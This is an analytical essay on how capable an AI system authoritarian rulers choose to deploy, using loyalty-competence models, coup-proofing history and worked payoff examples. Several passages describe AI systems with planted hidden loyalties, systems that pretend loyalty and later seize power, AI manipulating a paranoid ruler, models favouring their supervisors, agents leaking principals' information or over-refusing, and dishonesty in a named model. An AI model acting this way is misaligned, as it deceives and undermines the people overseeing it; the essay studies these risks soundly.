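# How Capable an AI System an Authoritarian State Chooses to Deploy

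## What an authoritarian state chooses when it deploys AI

Authoritarian states, meaning those whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch the population, censor what people write and process government paperwork. Some plan to go further. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government sectors, services and operations would run on AI that acts by itself within two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). How capable a system such a state will use depends partly on money and technology, but also on whether its rulers trust the system. Rulers who fear betrayal have often promoted loyal but mediocre subordinates over the most able ones, and they may prefer a limited machine for the same reason. But engineers can try to build obedience into a machine, which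 they cannot do with a general, so rulers may not have that reason to avoid capable AI.

Suppose a security ministry can afford one new system. It can buy cameras that only match faces against a list of wanted people. It can buy a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to draft reports for its analysts. Or it can buy an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or equipment. The agent could read the case files, decide which residents deserve attention and send the order to stop one of them at the airport.

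The more capable of these purchases are not necessarily more dangerous, because the ministry also decides what each system can do without human approval. It can make the agent ask an officer before every step, and it can connect the cameras to gates that close automatically.

### Capability, autonomy and access

Capability is how well an AI system can perform a range of tasks. Face-matching software may beat any human at its single task and still rank low in capability, because it can do nothing else. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving each step. Access is the data, networks, accounts and equipment that a system can reach. A state can reduce any one of these without changing the other two.

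The choice is easiest to see with autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since even a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare this to a workplace, where an employee may be fully able to do a job and still need a signature first. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they rated a data engineering agent's capability as high and deliberately gave it a lower level of autonomy. The ministry could likewise let its agent draft arrest orders that only an officer can issue, without making the agent any less capable. But this would do little to limit the agent if the officer signs whatever it drafts, and Zheng and colleagues note that even a system that only gives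 advice can make human decisions worse.

China imposed an access limit in March 2026, when government agencies and state-owned firms, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on office devices (Bloomberg Law, *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies*, 2026). For some employees, the ban extended to personal phones that used the company's network (The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). The restrictions kept OpenClaw away from the banks' files but did not make it less capable or make it ask permission more often. Conversely, Feng and colleagues describe an agent with a great deal of autonomy but almost no access, which runs all day unsupervised and can use only a calculator.

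A system with low capability can still do harm. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's Health Code assigned each person a colour, usually green, yellow or red, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how, during a 2022 run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red remotely to stop them travelling to a protest. This required no intelligence from the software, because people's freedom of movement already depended on the colour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, also indicates that the features that help authoritarian control, such as heavy reliance on automation and the merging of large databases, do not necessarily go with accurate or advanced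 AI.

In practice, the limits affect one another. Capability limits how much autonomy is worth granting, because there is no point in leaving a system alone with work it cannot do. Limiting autonomy, in turn, reduces some of the benefit that capability was supposed to bring. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, when officials must verify each alert from a surveillance system, alerts pile up and the system starts to lose the speed that made it attractive.

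A government that bans an AI agent from its offices is restricting access, and one that requires an officer to approve every decision is restricting autonomy. Neither policy shows that the government prefers a less able AI. A state shows that preference only when it chooses a worse system over a better one because it fears the better one, as suspicious rulers have chosen less able people.

### Why rulers fear able subordinates

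Political scientists call the human version the loyalty-competence trade-off, which a ruler faces when his most competent subordinates are also the most dangerous to him. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), the economist Konstantin Sonin argued that competent people notice sooner that a leader is weakening and change sides sooner, so the weaker a leader's position, the more he favours loyalty. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) sets out this argument formally. Sonin's example was Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional military leaders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. Sonin added that an autocrat can tolerate less incompetence in a minister than in a deputy in a tame parliament, because the minister has more responsibility.

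An able subordinate may also want the top job. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, previewing a theory he developed with two co-authors, argues that rulers differ in how much talent they dare to have next to them (Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*). Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Kemal Atatürk relied on the very capable İsmet İnönü for most of his fifteen years in power. Gehlbach argues that Atatürk could take this risk because he was capable enough himself.

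The guardianship dilemma is a related problem, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. The danger comes more from the organisation's strength than from anyone's talent, so a tank regiment beside the palace is a threat even under a dull colonel. With AI, the loyalty-competence trade-off is mostly about the system's capability, while the guardianship dilemma is at least as much about its access, meaning what it could switch off or shoot at if it obeyed the wrong person.

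Rulers respond with coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder, such as creating rival forces, rotating commanders frequently and promoting by loyalty. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria filled the posts that matter in a coup from a trusted family, tribe or sect, raised a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. Syria had gone through fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still in office when Quinlivan wrote, almost thirty years later. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that these policies make an army fight less effectively and reduce what a state gets for its military spending.

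One item on Quinlivan's list, encouraging expertise in the regular army, fits badly with the idea that these regimes prefer loyal mediocrities. The regimes he studied could tolerate some skill in the army because they had other armed forces in place to check it. A state could try something similar with AI, for instance by buying from competing suppliers or having one agency inspect another's systems. It could then keep capable systems without trusting any single one.

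A ruler wants all these arrangements to give him controllability, which for an AI system means how reliably he can direct, correct and stop it. He can get it by keeping the system weak or through built-in obedience, which is controllability produced by design, through training, filters, permissions or ownership of the model. For example, a ministry can train its agent to refuse certain requests, or give it an account that cannot open the leadership's files, without making the agent less capable.

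An AI system that appears obedient may have a hidden loyalty, which is a disposition to serve someone else that somebody has planted in the system and concealed from its owner. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use advanced AI to take over a state, compares such a system to a human spy, except that a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce.

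### Who chooses

"The state" does not buy software. Particular people do, and they are afraid of different things.

In a personal dictatorship, one man controls appointments and policy, and nobody around him can reliably overrule him. In a party regime, an organisation hands out careers and rewards by more or less settled rules, and its members defend it because they expect to keep benefiting. A single regime can shift between the two. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, draws on data about some 200 dictatorships and explains how some dictators gather power at the expense of the rest of the elite.

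The difference between personal and party rule probably matters for AI. A personal dictator has most to fear from whoever runs the system for him, so he would presumably like one that answers to him alone. A party's leading members have reason to fear such a system, because it would let their leader rule without them. They might prefer a weaker system, or an equally capable one that needs several of them to approve its use. Outsiders could mistake their caution about the leader for fear of the technology itself.

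Ministry officials worry about rival agencies and about blame. They may want the most impressive system on the market, or may resist one that makes half their department unnecessary. Provincial officials' concerns are even further from the ruler's. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that China's central government evaluates provincial officials on goals for keeping order, which gives them strong incentives to prevent protests and to manipulate the figures they report. The officials in Henan who changed the health codes used a control system for a local purpose, and some of the public anger was directed at Beijing.

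Central governments know about this problem. In October 2025 China's internet regulator and its planning agency issued guidance that encourages government offices to use AI for paperwork and surveillance, but urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as their superiors. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) do not recommend a particular model or supplier. A local office with little money can still use an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds) anyone can download, run and alter. This is cheap, but it gives the central government less control over what the model has learned to do.

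States also differ in their budgets. China built its surveillance over decades, on top of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments without that history can now buy key components as ready-made packages. Such a government chooses from what sellers will offer it at a price it can afford, so it may end up with a mediocre system for reasons unrelated to the ruler's fears.

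### Three views and where they part

One view is that rulers will treat a capable AI much as they have treated capable generals, and will keep it weak enough to control even when that puts them at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) offers a reason for such caution, concluding that "machine loyalty" will be no loyalty at all because no police force can threaten an AI agent into compliance.

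The opposite view is that a ruler has no reason to settle for a weak AI system, because its loyalty can be built in rather than earned, as a subordinate's must be. Forethought observes that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, and argues that advanced AI systems loyal to a single person could replace these workers.

A third position is that the AI may well obey, but the problem then becomes whether the people who build, own and instruct it are loyal. In experiments with eight leading AI models, *Loyalty Capture* (2026) found that a model's recommendations tended to favour the personal interests of the supervisor it reported to, even at the expense of the organisation it was meant to serve.

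These views disagree about facts, the oldest of which concern how autocrats choose officials. If autocrats regularly pass over able officials, there is a solid precedent for the prediction that they will deploy weak AI. If they do so only for certain posts, or only when they feel insecure, one would expect weak AI only in those cases.

Outside threats complicate the precedent further. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) summarises the usual theory, in which rulers put coup-proofing first unless they expect a strong challenge from outside the regime, in which case they put competence first. The article adds that an army can also betray a ruler by standing aside during mass protests. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) doubt that the dilemma is so severe. Officers who plan a coup must also think about defeating the state's enemy afterwards, so a dangerous enemy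 tends to keep them loyal. If threats push rulers towards competence, rivalry with other powers should push them towards capable AI. But this effect on loyalty depends on the officers' concern for their own future, and it is not obvious that software has anything equivalent.

The case for weak AI and the case for strong AI directly contradict each other on the technical question of whether engineers can build obedience into a system. Training a model to avoid every sensitive subject may also make it worse at its job, in which case the ruler would still be giving up competence for obedience. For those who think the problem lies with the people around the machine, even a perfectly obedient system would solve little, because someone still has to give it orders.

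Extra capability may also be of little value to the state. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI works well when the police want to confirm a suspect's identity, but far less well when they want to pick unknown opponents out of millions of ordinary people. They don't expect better models to fix this. If they are right, a ministry that buys face-matching cameras but not AI agents may have no use for the agents rather than be afraid of them. A ministry that had only thought agents were poor value should start buying them as they get cheaper, so continued refusal would suggest fear.

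## The view that rulers will keep AI weak enough to control

The prediction that rulers will keep AI weak rests on the loyalty-competence trade-off. The economists Egorov and Sonin found in 2011 that an able subordinate can be more dangerous than a dull one even if both are equally greedy, because the able one is better at judging when betrayal would be worthwhile. If the trade-off existed only because clever people are more ambitious, a ruler could avoid it by choosing a clever person without ambition, or a clever machine.

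### The dictator, the vizier and the enemy

Their model has a dictator, an enemy who wants to replace him, and a vizier, or chief adviser, whom the enemy can try to bribe. Holding on to power is worth Y to the dictator. The enemy is strong with probability q and otherwise weak. A strong enemy will overthrow the dictator unless he takes precautions, such as putting loyal troops on the streets, which cost C. A weak enemy always fails. The dictator would like to take precautions only when the enemy is strong, but he cannot judge the enemy's strength himself and has to rely on the vizier.

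Competence, θ, is a vizier's skill at telling weak enemies from strong ones. Every vizier recognises a strong enemy, but he recognises a weak one only with probability θ and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one. At θ = 1 he is never wrong, and at θ = 0 he takes every enemy for a strong one. A more competent vizier saves the dictator money on precautions against enemies who would have failed anyway.

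The dictator picks a vizier and promises him a wage, w. The enemy then appears, the vizier judges its strength, and the enemy offers him a bribe to report that all is well. The most the enemy can afford is equally likely to be any amount from zero to A. If the vizier refuses and gives a warning, the dictator takes precautions, survives and pays the wage. If the vizier accepts, the dictator does nothing. The enemy then wins and pays the bribe if it is strong. If it is weak, it loses, and the dictator stays in power and pays the vizier nothing.

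Both the wage and the punishment therefore depend on the dictator's survival. Egorov and Sonin point out that this limits what a personal dictator can achieve with any incentive, since he cannot punish anyone after he has fallen.

A vizier who believes that the enemy is strong can give the warning and be certain of his wage, or he can gamble on a bribe that he will collect only if he is right. If he is sure of his judgement, he will accept any bribe above his wage. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that he is right, the bribe has to exceed his wage by more than two-thirds. The mediocre vizier asks for more than the able one because he is less confident that the enemy will survive to pay him, not because he is more honest.

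This leaves the dictator with two costs that pull in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that the vizier judges the enemy to be strong, rightly or wrongly. It equals 1 − θ(1 − q), so it falls as competence rises, and a lower p means less spending on precautions. But when the vizier does judge the enemy to be strong, he is right with probability q/p, which rises as p falls, so his loyalty becomes more expensive. For any given chance of keeping the vizier loyal, the dictator does best where Cp + Aq/p is lowest, which is at p = √(Aq/C). In terms of competence, his best choice is

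θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q)

or the nearest possible value if this falls below 0 or above 1.

A richer enemy (a higher A) lowers the competence the dictator chooses, because it can make larger offers. More expensive precautions (a higher C) raise it, because false alarms then cost more. A greater chance that the enemy is strong (a higher q) lowers it when A is at least as large as C, and can raise or lower it when A is smaller. The value of power, Y, does not appear in the formula, so a dictator with more to lose pays his vizier more but does not choose a less competent one.

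### A worked example

Suppose power is worth 30, the enemy can raise at most 10, precautions cost 8, and the enemy is strong with probability 0.6. The dictator then does best with a vizier whose competence is about 0.335, pays him about 5.9, and can expect a payoff of about 16.3. These figures depart from the paper's Assumption 1, because its closed-form wage is positive only if Y exceeds A, which that assumption rules out.

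The table sets this vizier beside the worst and the best possible ones, with the wage that suits the dictator in each case.

| Vizier's competence | Wage | Bribe needed to buy him | Chance that the dictator falls | Dictator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10% | 16.2 |
| 0.335 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9% | 16.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 14% | 15.5 |

The infallible vizier earns the most and is still the cheapest to bribe. But hiring him lowers the dictator's payoff by only about 5%, and hiring the worst vizier lowers it by almost nothing, so at these figures the dictator has only a weak reason to avoid a brilliant one.

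The dictator's choice of vizier is more sensitive than his payoff. If the enemy can raise 12 instead of 10, the best competence drops to about 0.13, and the dictator's chance of falling roughly doubles to 18%. If precautions cost 10 instead of 8, the best competence rises to about 0.56. The second result has a parallel in policing, where a regime that loses little by detaining harmless people has less to gain from an adviser, human or artificial, who can tell them from real opponents.

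The example also assumes that the dictator needs a vizier to organise the precautions. If he could always take them himself, he would keep 30 − 8 = 22, which is more than any vizier in the table can give him. In The Moscow Times, Sonin called the model a "toy model", like those in a school physics course, which give a rough idea of how something works but are often useless for precise forecasts.

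### Better prospects and higher stakes

Ability can also weaken loyalty for reasons unrelated to inside information. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who has an ordinary job, such as running economic policy, and who also decides how loyal to be. The more loyal he is, the more likely the dictator is to survive. In the model, an able subordinate has better prospects of finding a post under the next ruler, so he has less to fear from the dictator's fall and does less to prevent it.

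In Zakharov's model, dictators who value economic performance hire able people anyway and have shorter careers as a result. Dictators who care more about the future, or who gain little from competence, hire incompetent subordinates more often. This would explain why long-serving dictators do not, on the whole, run their economies better.

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) return to the adviser who knows more than the ruler and ask what happens as the ruler becomes more repressive. The ruler chooses between a safe policy, which is costly, and a risky one, which is free. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and chooses the risky policy. His adviser receives a signal about whether he is vulnerable. The adviser's competence, θ, is now the probability that this signal is correct, and it ranges from ½ (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty).

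A loyal adviser earns a wage, w. An adviser who lies suffers a punishment, π, if the ruler survives, and collects a reward from the opposition if the ruler falls. With q now standing for the probability that the ruler is vulnerable, an adviser who has seen that the ruler is in danger will lie about it only if the reward is larger than

R* = w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)

Suppose the adviser's wage w and the punishment π are both 1, and the ruler is as likely to be vulnerable as not. An adviser who is right 60% of the time will betray the ruler for anything above 2.3, and one who is right 90% of the time will do so for anything above 1.2. If the ruler makes the punishment ten times as harsh, the first adviser's price rises to 8.3 and the second's to 2.2. The price of an adviser who is always right stays at 1, his wage, however harsh the punishment, because he lies only when he knows the ruler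 will fall and so never expects to be punished.

The wage is fixed in this model, so a ruler with more to lose cannot pay his adviser more, as he could in the 2011 version, and instead chooses a less competent one. Executing defeated opponents reduces the chance of a challenge in the near future, but it also gives a successor reason to execute the ruler, because a deposed leader with that record would be dangerous if he returned to power. The ruler then risks losing his life as well as his office, so he puts even more weight on loyalty.

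The dictator can eventually make a disastrous decision even though nobody has betrayed him, because the people around him are not competent enough to see what is coming. Egorov and Sonin think that something like this led to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By then, Vladimir Putin had appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to high office. Egorov and Sonin consider only rulers who do better with an adviser than by always playing safe or always taking the risk. The worked example above would not meet this condition if the dictator could take precautions by himself.

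If this reasoning applies to AI, the rulers who have repressed the most are likely to choose the weakest systems, because they have the most to fear from losing office. New or secure rulers are likely to be more willing to use a strong one.

### From viziers to machines

Not all the writers who have warned dictators about AI expect them to listen. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), argues that a dictator who gives AI too much authority may become its puppet. He writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power would be by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". Tiberius governed Rome from the island of Capri, where for some years much of his news reached him through Sejanus, the commander of his guard.

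Harari considers autocracies more exposed to this than democracies because an AI would have fewer people to win over. He argues in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that even if an AI learned to manipulate an American president, it might meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court and state governors.

Harari means this as a warning, not a forecast that rulers will hold back. He says the only thing missing for such a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top, and he worries that some of them will come to trust it. In the economic models, an insecure dictator responds to danger by choosing a weaker adviser. A ruler as suspicious as Harari's Tiberius might instead choose a powerful AI because he no longer trusts any human being.

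*Algorithmic A-Legality* offers a more direct argument for restraint, claiming that nobody can threaten a machine into loyalty. It predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, and adds that an agent can copy itself or move elsewhere much faster than a human conspirator.

A ruler's inability to punish a machine may matter less than it seems to. In Egorov and Sonin's later model, the threat of punishment also has little effect on a very well-informed human adviser. A ruler therefore loses little deterrence by replacing a brilliant official with a machine, though he would lose more by replacing a mediocre one.

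In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) comes closest to predicting restraint. He distinguishes "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first is likely to lose power to it. He adds that today's military AI is tool AI because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology.

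Tegmark applied this view to Beijing in an interview for CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said the Chinese government wants to be in control, so it would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist.

Tegmark's argument leads to a narrower prediction than the economic models. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator gives up some competence in every adviser he appoints, and gives up more as his position gets worse. Tegmark would have governments go "full steam ahead" with any tool AI that meets safety standards, so a ruler who followed his reasoning would have no reason to prefer a mediocre surveillance system to an excellent one. Such a ruler would hold back only from systems that nobody can control. The reasoning also applies to every government, since Tegmark thinks the US and Chinese governments would both lose power to AGI.

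It also depends on rulers sharing his view of the technology. If China's leaders came to believe that their own engineers could control AGI, their wish to stay in power might be a reason to build it.

### The story about Musk in Beijing

As evidence that Chinese officials see the danger, Tegmark told CNBC a story he had heard from Elon Musk. Tegmark said that in early 2023 Musk told Chinese officials at a "high level meeting" that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would control China. In his account, some of the officials had not thought about this and reacted strongly, and China brought out its first AI regulations less than a month later. China's foreign ministry was not immediately available to comment, and CNBC did not report a response from Musk, which it had requested through his company Tesla.

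Musk's own account is more modest. Butts (2023), in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, reports a live audio conversation in July 2023 in which Musk said he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the party's power. "I think that resonated," he said. China's internet regulator published its rules on generative AI in mid-July, about six weeks after his three-day visit at the end of May, but it had released a draft in April, so his warning can hardly have prompted them.

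Musk also had a reason to present Beijing as cooperative. Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, and in the same conversation he acknowledged "some vested interests in China", as the journalist Anna Edgerton reported. He told US senators that September about his talks with the officials, according to an unnamed person in the room who spoke to Fortune (2023). The story has since spread through summaries such as OODA Loop's *China's AI balancing act*, which repeats CNBC's report, but Musk is the only source for how the officials reacted. At best, his account suggests that he worried some of them, not that they decided to hold AI back.

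The evidence that China's leadership worries about control is stronger. In January 2026 Xi Jinping told senior officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and that China must not let it "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the government fears AI could endanger the party and enforces tough rules on chatbots, but also hopes Chinese models will stay competitive.

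This does not sound like a government that wants weaker AI. It is closer to what Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, expected when CNBC interviewed her for the same report as Tegmark. She would not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities out of fear for party rule, and said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She thought China would try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology was allowed to do at home. Such restrictions would reduce the system's autonomy or access without making it less capable.

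### Which parts of the argument need ambition

Some reasons to fear an able vizier apply only if he wants something for himself. The clearest case is a model that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a ruler's right-hand man may try to seize power in a coup. The ruler has to share the profits of office to keep him content, and an abler man needs a larger share. Most rulers in the model therefore want someone neither too incompetent nor too competent. The three call this the Molotov Principle, after the dependable deputy Stalin had instead of a brilliant one like Trotsky.

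An AI system that writes police reports has no evident desire for wealth. Tegmark replies that someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it has goals in the human sense. The kind of takeover he fears requires only that a system competently pursue an objective that conflicts with the ruler's. But the ruler's position then differs from the one in Gehlbach's model, because the ruler cannot buy off the system with a share of the profits.

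Zakharov's argument depends even more on human motives. A capable finance minister is less loyal because he expects to keep his career under the next ruler. A capable AI system would also be useful to the next ruler, but if it does not care whether it is used in the future, it has no such reason to neglect its current work. It might, however, serve a usurper just as well.

Most of the results in Egorov and Sonin's models depend on bribery, which also needs an agent who wants what the enemy is offering. A machine that wants nothing gets no benefit from a wage or a bribe and does not mind punishment, so it is indifferent between loyalty and betrayal. Egorov and Sonin assume, to keep the mathematics simple, that an indifferent adviser obeys. That assumption hardly matters for human beings, who are seldom exactly indifferent, but it would be enough to make such a machine loyal in the model. People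 who expect rulers to choose capable AI in effect solve the model again for an adviser that nobody can bribe.

An enemy might not need to bribe a machine, because someone who breaks into a surveillance system can simply change its reports. *Algorithmic A-Legality* stresses that states are increasingly vulnerable to hacking and to misuse by other agents, including AI agents. This is a serious danger to a ruler, but better judgement does not make a system easier to subvert in this way, as it makes a vizier easier to bribe. The able vizier is cheap to bribe because he knows that the enemy will win, whereas a hacked system reports what the hacker wants whether or not it has worked out who will win.

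The argument about information carries over to AI most easily. Egorov and Sonin observe that a ruler who relies on what only his subordinates know is in effect sharing power with them. They have "real authority" even if he has formal authority, and they don't need to be ambitious to have it. If an AI system reads a million case files and gives the interior minister ten names, the minister can decide what to do about those ten people, but the system's selection determines which people he considers at all.

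Legal scholars treat this kind of discretion as a problem in itself. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests placing AI agents under a general duty of loyalty to the people they act for. It also raises the possibility of training "humble" agents, which are uncertain about what their principal wants and so are more likely to ask. A ruler could adopt either idea without choosing a less able system, though an agent that frequently asks is less autonomous.

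But an information advantage alone gives a ruler no reason to want weak AI. If an adviser has exactly the ruler's aims, the ruler should want him to know as much as possible. The ruler has a reason to want weak AI only if something also distorts its advice, and recent experiments show that AI models can give distorted advice without being bribed.

*Loyalty Capture* found in experiments that models favoured their supervisors without being told to. The bias was stronger when the supervisor was a company's chief executive than when the model reported to the board or an outside auditor. A dictator might welcome this bias in a system that reports directly to him, but in a ministry's system it would favour the minister.

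*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a different problem in agents that deal with several parties at once. They either leaked information belonging to the person they worked for or refused too many requests they should have carried out. Prompts and further training moved the models from one fault towards the other, and no version did well on both. The paper cites a similar pattern in the AI company Anthropic's account of its own models. Training in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving it out made the next version more honest but easier to scam. This trade-off resembles a ruler's choice between loyalty and competence, except that it comes from the training rather than from anything the model stands to gain.

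The central claim of Egorov and Sonin's models is that greater competence itself makes an adviser more likely to betray. The experiments in *Loyal Agents* (2026) do not show that pattern. The researchers trained AI models to protect the interests of the person they served against counterparties who tried to exploit gaps in information. In these tests, the training did not make the models worse at mathematical reasoning or at understanding stories, but training in those subjects alone brought no comparable gain in loyalty.

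The case for weak AI is therefore strongest when it rests on how easily officials can check a system's work, rather than on ambition. An official can go through a simple system's work and see where it went wrong. A more capable system should make fewer mistakes, but the official may be unable to follow its reasoning, which would make an error or a hidden loyalty harder to notice. A ruler who fears this might reasonably accept worse performance from a system his staff understand.

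A ruler could also keep the better system and restrict what it can do. In McMahon and Slantchev's model of the guardianship dilemma, as Egorov and Sonin describe it, the ruler similarly appoints the most competent general available and controls him by underfunding him.

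## The view that built-in obedience makes weak AI unnecessary

A ruler would have less reason to avoid deploying a capable AI system if it had no motive to betray him. A general has relatives to enrich, allies who will rise with him and perhaps a career under the next ruler. An AI system has none of these, so a ruler could choose it for its ability alone.

A ruler can also copy, inspect and correct an AI system in ways that are impossible with a general. He can copy a system he trusts into ten thousand posts, whereas a trustworthy officer can fill only one. His inspectors can read the system's training data and the log of everything it has done. If they find a fault, engineers can retrain the system and install the corrected version everywhere, or switch it off. In its study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends audits of this kind, along with a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons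 that would work even if the AI inside them misbehaved. These recommendations are meant to protect governments from coups, which dictators also fear.

Coup-proofing an army usually makes it worse at fighting, but inspecting an AI system does not make it less capable. A ruler could therefore check a system as suspiciously as Hafez al-Asad checked his officers and still use it at full capability.

### The dictator and a machine nobody can bribe

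The example of the dictator and his vizier can show what such a machine might be worth. Suppose the dictator replaces the vizier with a machine that always reports what it believes, takes no bribes and needs no wage. This illustration, which Egorov and Sonin did not publish, uses the earlier figures: power is worth 30, precautions cost 8, and the enemy is strong with probability 0.6.

The machine sounds the alarm whenever the enemy is strong, and also whenever it mistakes a weak enemy for a strong one. The dictator takes precautions each time and never falls, so his payoff is

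Y − C[q + (1 − θ)(1 − q)]

The expression in brackets is the chance of an alarm. It falls as competence, θ, rises, and a more competent machine is no easier to bribe, so the dictator chooses θ = 1 and gets 30 − 8 × 0.6 = 25.2. The enemy's wealth, which led him to choose a less competent vizier, no longer appears in the formula, so it doesn't limit how competent a machine he chooses.

| Adviser | Competence | Dictator's payoff |
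|---|---|---|
| Human vizier (the dictator's best choice) | 0.335 | 16.3 |
| Loyal machine | 0 | 22.0 |
| Loyal machine | 0.335 | 23.1 |
| Loyal machine | 1 | 25.2 |

A machine as competent as the human vizier is worth 6.8 more to the dictator. He saves about 5.1 in wages and gains 2.8 by no longer risking betrayal, but he spends about 1.1 more on precautions because a bribed vizier would sometimes have left them out. Raising the machine's competence to the maximum adds only another 2.1.

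Most of the gain therefore comes from loyalty, and a ruler may be happy to buy an obedient system of modest skill. The best system is worth 3.2 more to him than the worst, so he should buy the worst if the price difference is larger than that. A dictatorship's use of mediocre AI is not enough to show that its ruler fears anything better.

However, a machine with no competence is useful only if the dictator needs somebody to organise the precautions, because its constant alarms give him no information. If he could take precautions without help, even the best machine would add only 3.2, all of it through better judgement.

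So how capable an AI system a ruler wants probably depends on its job. He may care mainly about obedience if the system carries out orders, such as guarding a palace. But a system that tells him who is plotting against him is of little use without good judgement, however obedient it is, so he would want the most capable one he could get.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most developed argument that AI could free a ruler from depending on his subordinates, in their Forethought study. The soldiers and officials a dictator now relies on limit what he can do, because they can refuse an order, carry it out half-heartedly or tell others about it. Replacing them with AI systems loyal to him alone would remove this limit.

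The study is mainly about seizing power, but its argument also applies to keeping it. Forethought suggests that after a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, and that strikes and civil disobedience might no longer work against him. It adds that many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. A ruler might therefore want AI for the extra work it can do, even if he already trusts his officials.

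Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, especially in armies and governments, but fears that leaders will overcome it. In one of its scenarios, a country under threat of war hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put his directives first, even though the media protest and officials resign.

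An established autocrat would face fewer of these obstacles, since he already controls most of the courts and newspapers. In that respect the argument fits him better than the elected president in the scenario. The main resistance would probably come from people inside his regime who realise that he will soon no longer need them.

The argument assumes very capable AI. Forethought describes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, public administration and cyberattack, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 it said such systems were far beyond existing AI, but estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of one. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American worker. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that a humanoid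 robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production, though robots would need much better technology to match people at every task.

These requirements give a ruler a strong reason to want a capable system. An obedient program that drafts memos leaves him as dependent on his generals as before, because it cannot do what they do. The worked example leaves this out by assuming that even the least competent machine can organise the precautions. If only a very capable system can replace the people he fears, a ruler who wants to be rid of them needs one.

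The argument also depends on the system obeying the ruler rather than someone else. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to use AI in a coup. A dictator who rents his AI from a foreign company, or whose security chief controls the passwords, may have made someone else powerful.

Forethought says its warning about AI-enabled coups holds whether or not developers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. If they fail without noticing, a system might pretend to be loyal, help someone seize power and later take that power for itself. Such coups are therefore a danger even if the AI only appears loyal, but capable AI is a good choice for the ruler only if it is actually obedient.

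Military competition may push rulers in the same direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper. Refusing to adopt it may even look irresponsible. But the paper also predicts that automated military operations will become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. An autocrat who gave in to this pressure could have a stronger army but understand it less well.

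### Soldiers who may refuse to fire

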